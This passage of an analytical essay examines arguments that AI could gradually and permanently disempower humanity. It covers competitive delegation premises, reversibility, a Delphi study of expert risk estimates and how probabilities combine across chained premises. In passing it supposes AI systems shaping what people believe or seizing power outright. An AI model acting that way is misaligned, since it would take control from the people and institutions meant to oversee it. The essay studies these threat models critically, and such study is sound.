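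The second and third outcomes can be hard to tell apart. A ruler may sign every order and still depend on AI for everything he knows about his country. Bales discusses a related case, in which AI systems steer civilisation indirectly by shaping what people want and believe. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues. We could test whether a ruler was in control by seeing what happened when he ordered something the systems had advised against.

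The fifth premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about most people than about everyone. If most people can't refuse AI and the economy no longer needs them, they have few ways to put pressure on those who direct the AI. For nobody to be in control, the owners and rulers must also lose control of systems that they have strong reasons to keep controlling. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

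### When would the loss be permanent?

People sometimes lose power and later get it back. Communist rule in Eastern Europe looked permanent to many people until it collapsed in 1989. In several countries it fell partly because soldiers and police did not fire on the crowds. A government with obedient AI police would not face the risk of its police refusing orders, so people may regain control less often than they have in the past.

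*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a path on which AI takes over important authority, people lose meaningful agency, and the realistic ways of restoring that agency disappear. Each step needs its own evidence, and the paper treats the permanence of the loss as something that must be shown separately. People who have delegated a lot may still have the right to overrule the AI systems, something to replace them with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

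By this standard, the amount of delegation is a poor guide to the danger. A country could delegate 90 percent of its administrative decisions but keep a trained reserve of officials, several suppliers and a court that can suspend any system. Another could delegate 30 percent, including vote counting and command of the police, and have no way to reverse it. People in the second country might still be healthy and well off, because permanent disempowerment as the analysis defines it doesn't require poverty.

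The analysis gives no probability for permanent disempowerment. One would be hard to justify from past cases, because no society has yet handed so much authority to machines.

### What 272 experts estimated

The closest thing to an expert estimate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one had three rounds, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all of them. They came from 37 countries, but mostly from Europe and North America.

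The study covered 24 risks, including "loss of human agency and autonomy", in which people delegate key decisions to AI or AI makes decisions that reduce human control. As a result, people might feel disempowered, become unable to shape a fulfilling life, or lose some of their ability to think for themselves. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they had relevant knowledge, and 127 listed this one among their areas of expertise.

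MIT FutureTech, which led the study with the University of Queensland, has published the wording of the question. The researchers asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from the risk between 2025 and 2030, assuming business as usual. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, then did the same for a scenario in which governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

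Even with those mitigation efforts, the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Five risks stayed above 10 percent. Loss of human agency was not one of them, so its estimate was between 5 and 10 percent.

The experts' 5 to 10 percent is the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, which is different from the chance of disempowerment. Under MIT FutureTech's definitions, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy, among other things. If banks delegated carelessly to AI and lost $100 billion, that would count even if people were fully in charge again the next day. The 2030 limit also excludes a slow loss of influence that became irreversible in 2045. Only some of the definitions, such as the one for authoritarian lock-in, come close to permanent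 disempowerment.

The experts' comments suggest that they had different dangers in mind. One gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5 percent with mitigations, citing gradual disempowerment and value lock-in. Another worried about suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support. A third feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could just turn them off to find out what had gone wrong. We can't use an average of their answers to judge how likely any one of these dangers is.

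The panel may also have been more worried than other well-informed people. According to the study, experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The experts thought power centralisation, which covers the concentration of power and wealth among those who control AI, was somewhat more likely to cause a catastrophe, at 18 percent under business as usual and 11 percent with mitigations. This fits Roger's view that concentrated human power is the more likely danger, but only loosely, because the two risks overlap and partly different groups of experts rated them. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says the 24 probabilities should not be combined into one figure because of such overlaps.

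### Multiplying the five premises

Another way to estimate the risk is to give each of the five premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the probabilities. The premises are that delegating gives an advantage, that those who refuse fall behind competitors, that reliance makes delegation harder to reverse, that collective refusal fails, and that people then lose influence. The table shows the result when all five probabilities are equal.

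| Probability of each premise | Probability that all five hold |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 |

Calling a premise "likely" could mean giving it a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, but the final probability is more than seven times higher if every premise gets 0.9 rather than 0.6. Two people could therefore agree that every premise is likely and still disagree about whether the whole argument is.

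The answer also depends on whether the fifth premise means that most people lose their influence or that no human keeps any. Suppose each of the first four premises has a probability of 0.9, so that all four hold with a probability of 0.66. If there is then a 0.8 chance that most people lose their influence and a 0.3 chance that no human keeps any, the overall probabilities are 0.52 and 0.20. These figures are invented, but they show why an estimate of "disempowerment" is hard to interpret unless it specifies who loses power.

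#### Why each premise depends on the others

The same facts can make several of the premises true together, so it would be a mistake to estimate each one's probability separately and multiply them. If AI becomes far better than people at almost everything, delegating to it brings a large advantage, those who refuse lose a lot, and countries have more reason to break an agreement. Most of the premises become doubtful if AI improves only a little.

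Suppose the two futures are equally likely. Each premise has a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The average for each premise is 0.6, and multiplying the five averages gives 0.08. But the chance that all five hold is 0.59 in the first future and 0.002 in the second, which averages to 0.30. In this example, ignoring the connection between the premises understates the risk by a factor of almost four.

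The second premise could also make the fourth less likely. If competition visibly ruins firms that keep people in charge, those firms have a strong reason to demand a law that binds everyone. To judge whether collective refusal would fail, we should imagine what people would do in a world where AI is profitable, those who refuse it are suffering and skills are fading. Evidence from 2026, when most firms can refuse AI fairly cheaply, is only a rough guide.

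#### How a long chain can mislead

Dividing almost any claim into enough steps can make it look unlikely. If someone split these five premises into ten and gave each a probability of 0.9, the combined probability would fall from 0.59 to 0.35, although nothing about the world would have changed. People are often reluctant to say they are 98 percent sure of anything, so they tend to underestimate the combined probability when there are many steps.

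A detailed chain of events can also make an outcome seem too likely, because when each event follows naturally from the one before, readers may not notice how many things had to go wrong. It helps to estimate the probability of the final outcome directly as well, and to look for the reason if that estimate is far from the one the chain gives.

Treating the premises as simply true or false also ignores variation between sectors and countries. Refusing may be a competitive disadvantage in banking but not in nursing, and a skill that fades in one country may survive in another. Anyone who assigns a probability to the whole chain has to specify how much of society must be affected and by when. Without a date, someone who expects disempowerment by 2035 and someone who expects it by 2200 could give the same number.

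#### Other routes to the same outcome

Even a perfect estimate for the five premises would cover only one route to disempowerment. AI systems might seize power before people depended on them, or a small group might use AI to carry out a coup. People might also hand over one decision after another because they liked the results, without any pressure from competitors. They could then lose control even though the second premise was false.

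If the five premises gave an 8 percent chance of disempowerment and all other routes together gave an independent 10 percent chance, the overall risk would be about 17 percent. But the routes are unlikely to be independent. If Douglas is right that gradual dependence makes a takeover easier, reducing competitive pressure would lower both risks. So it could be worth doing even for someone who thinks competition alone would probably never disempower humanity.
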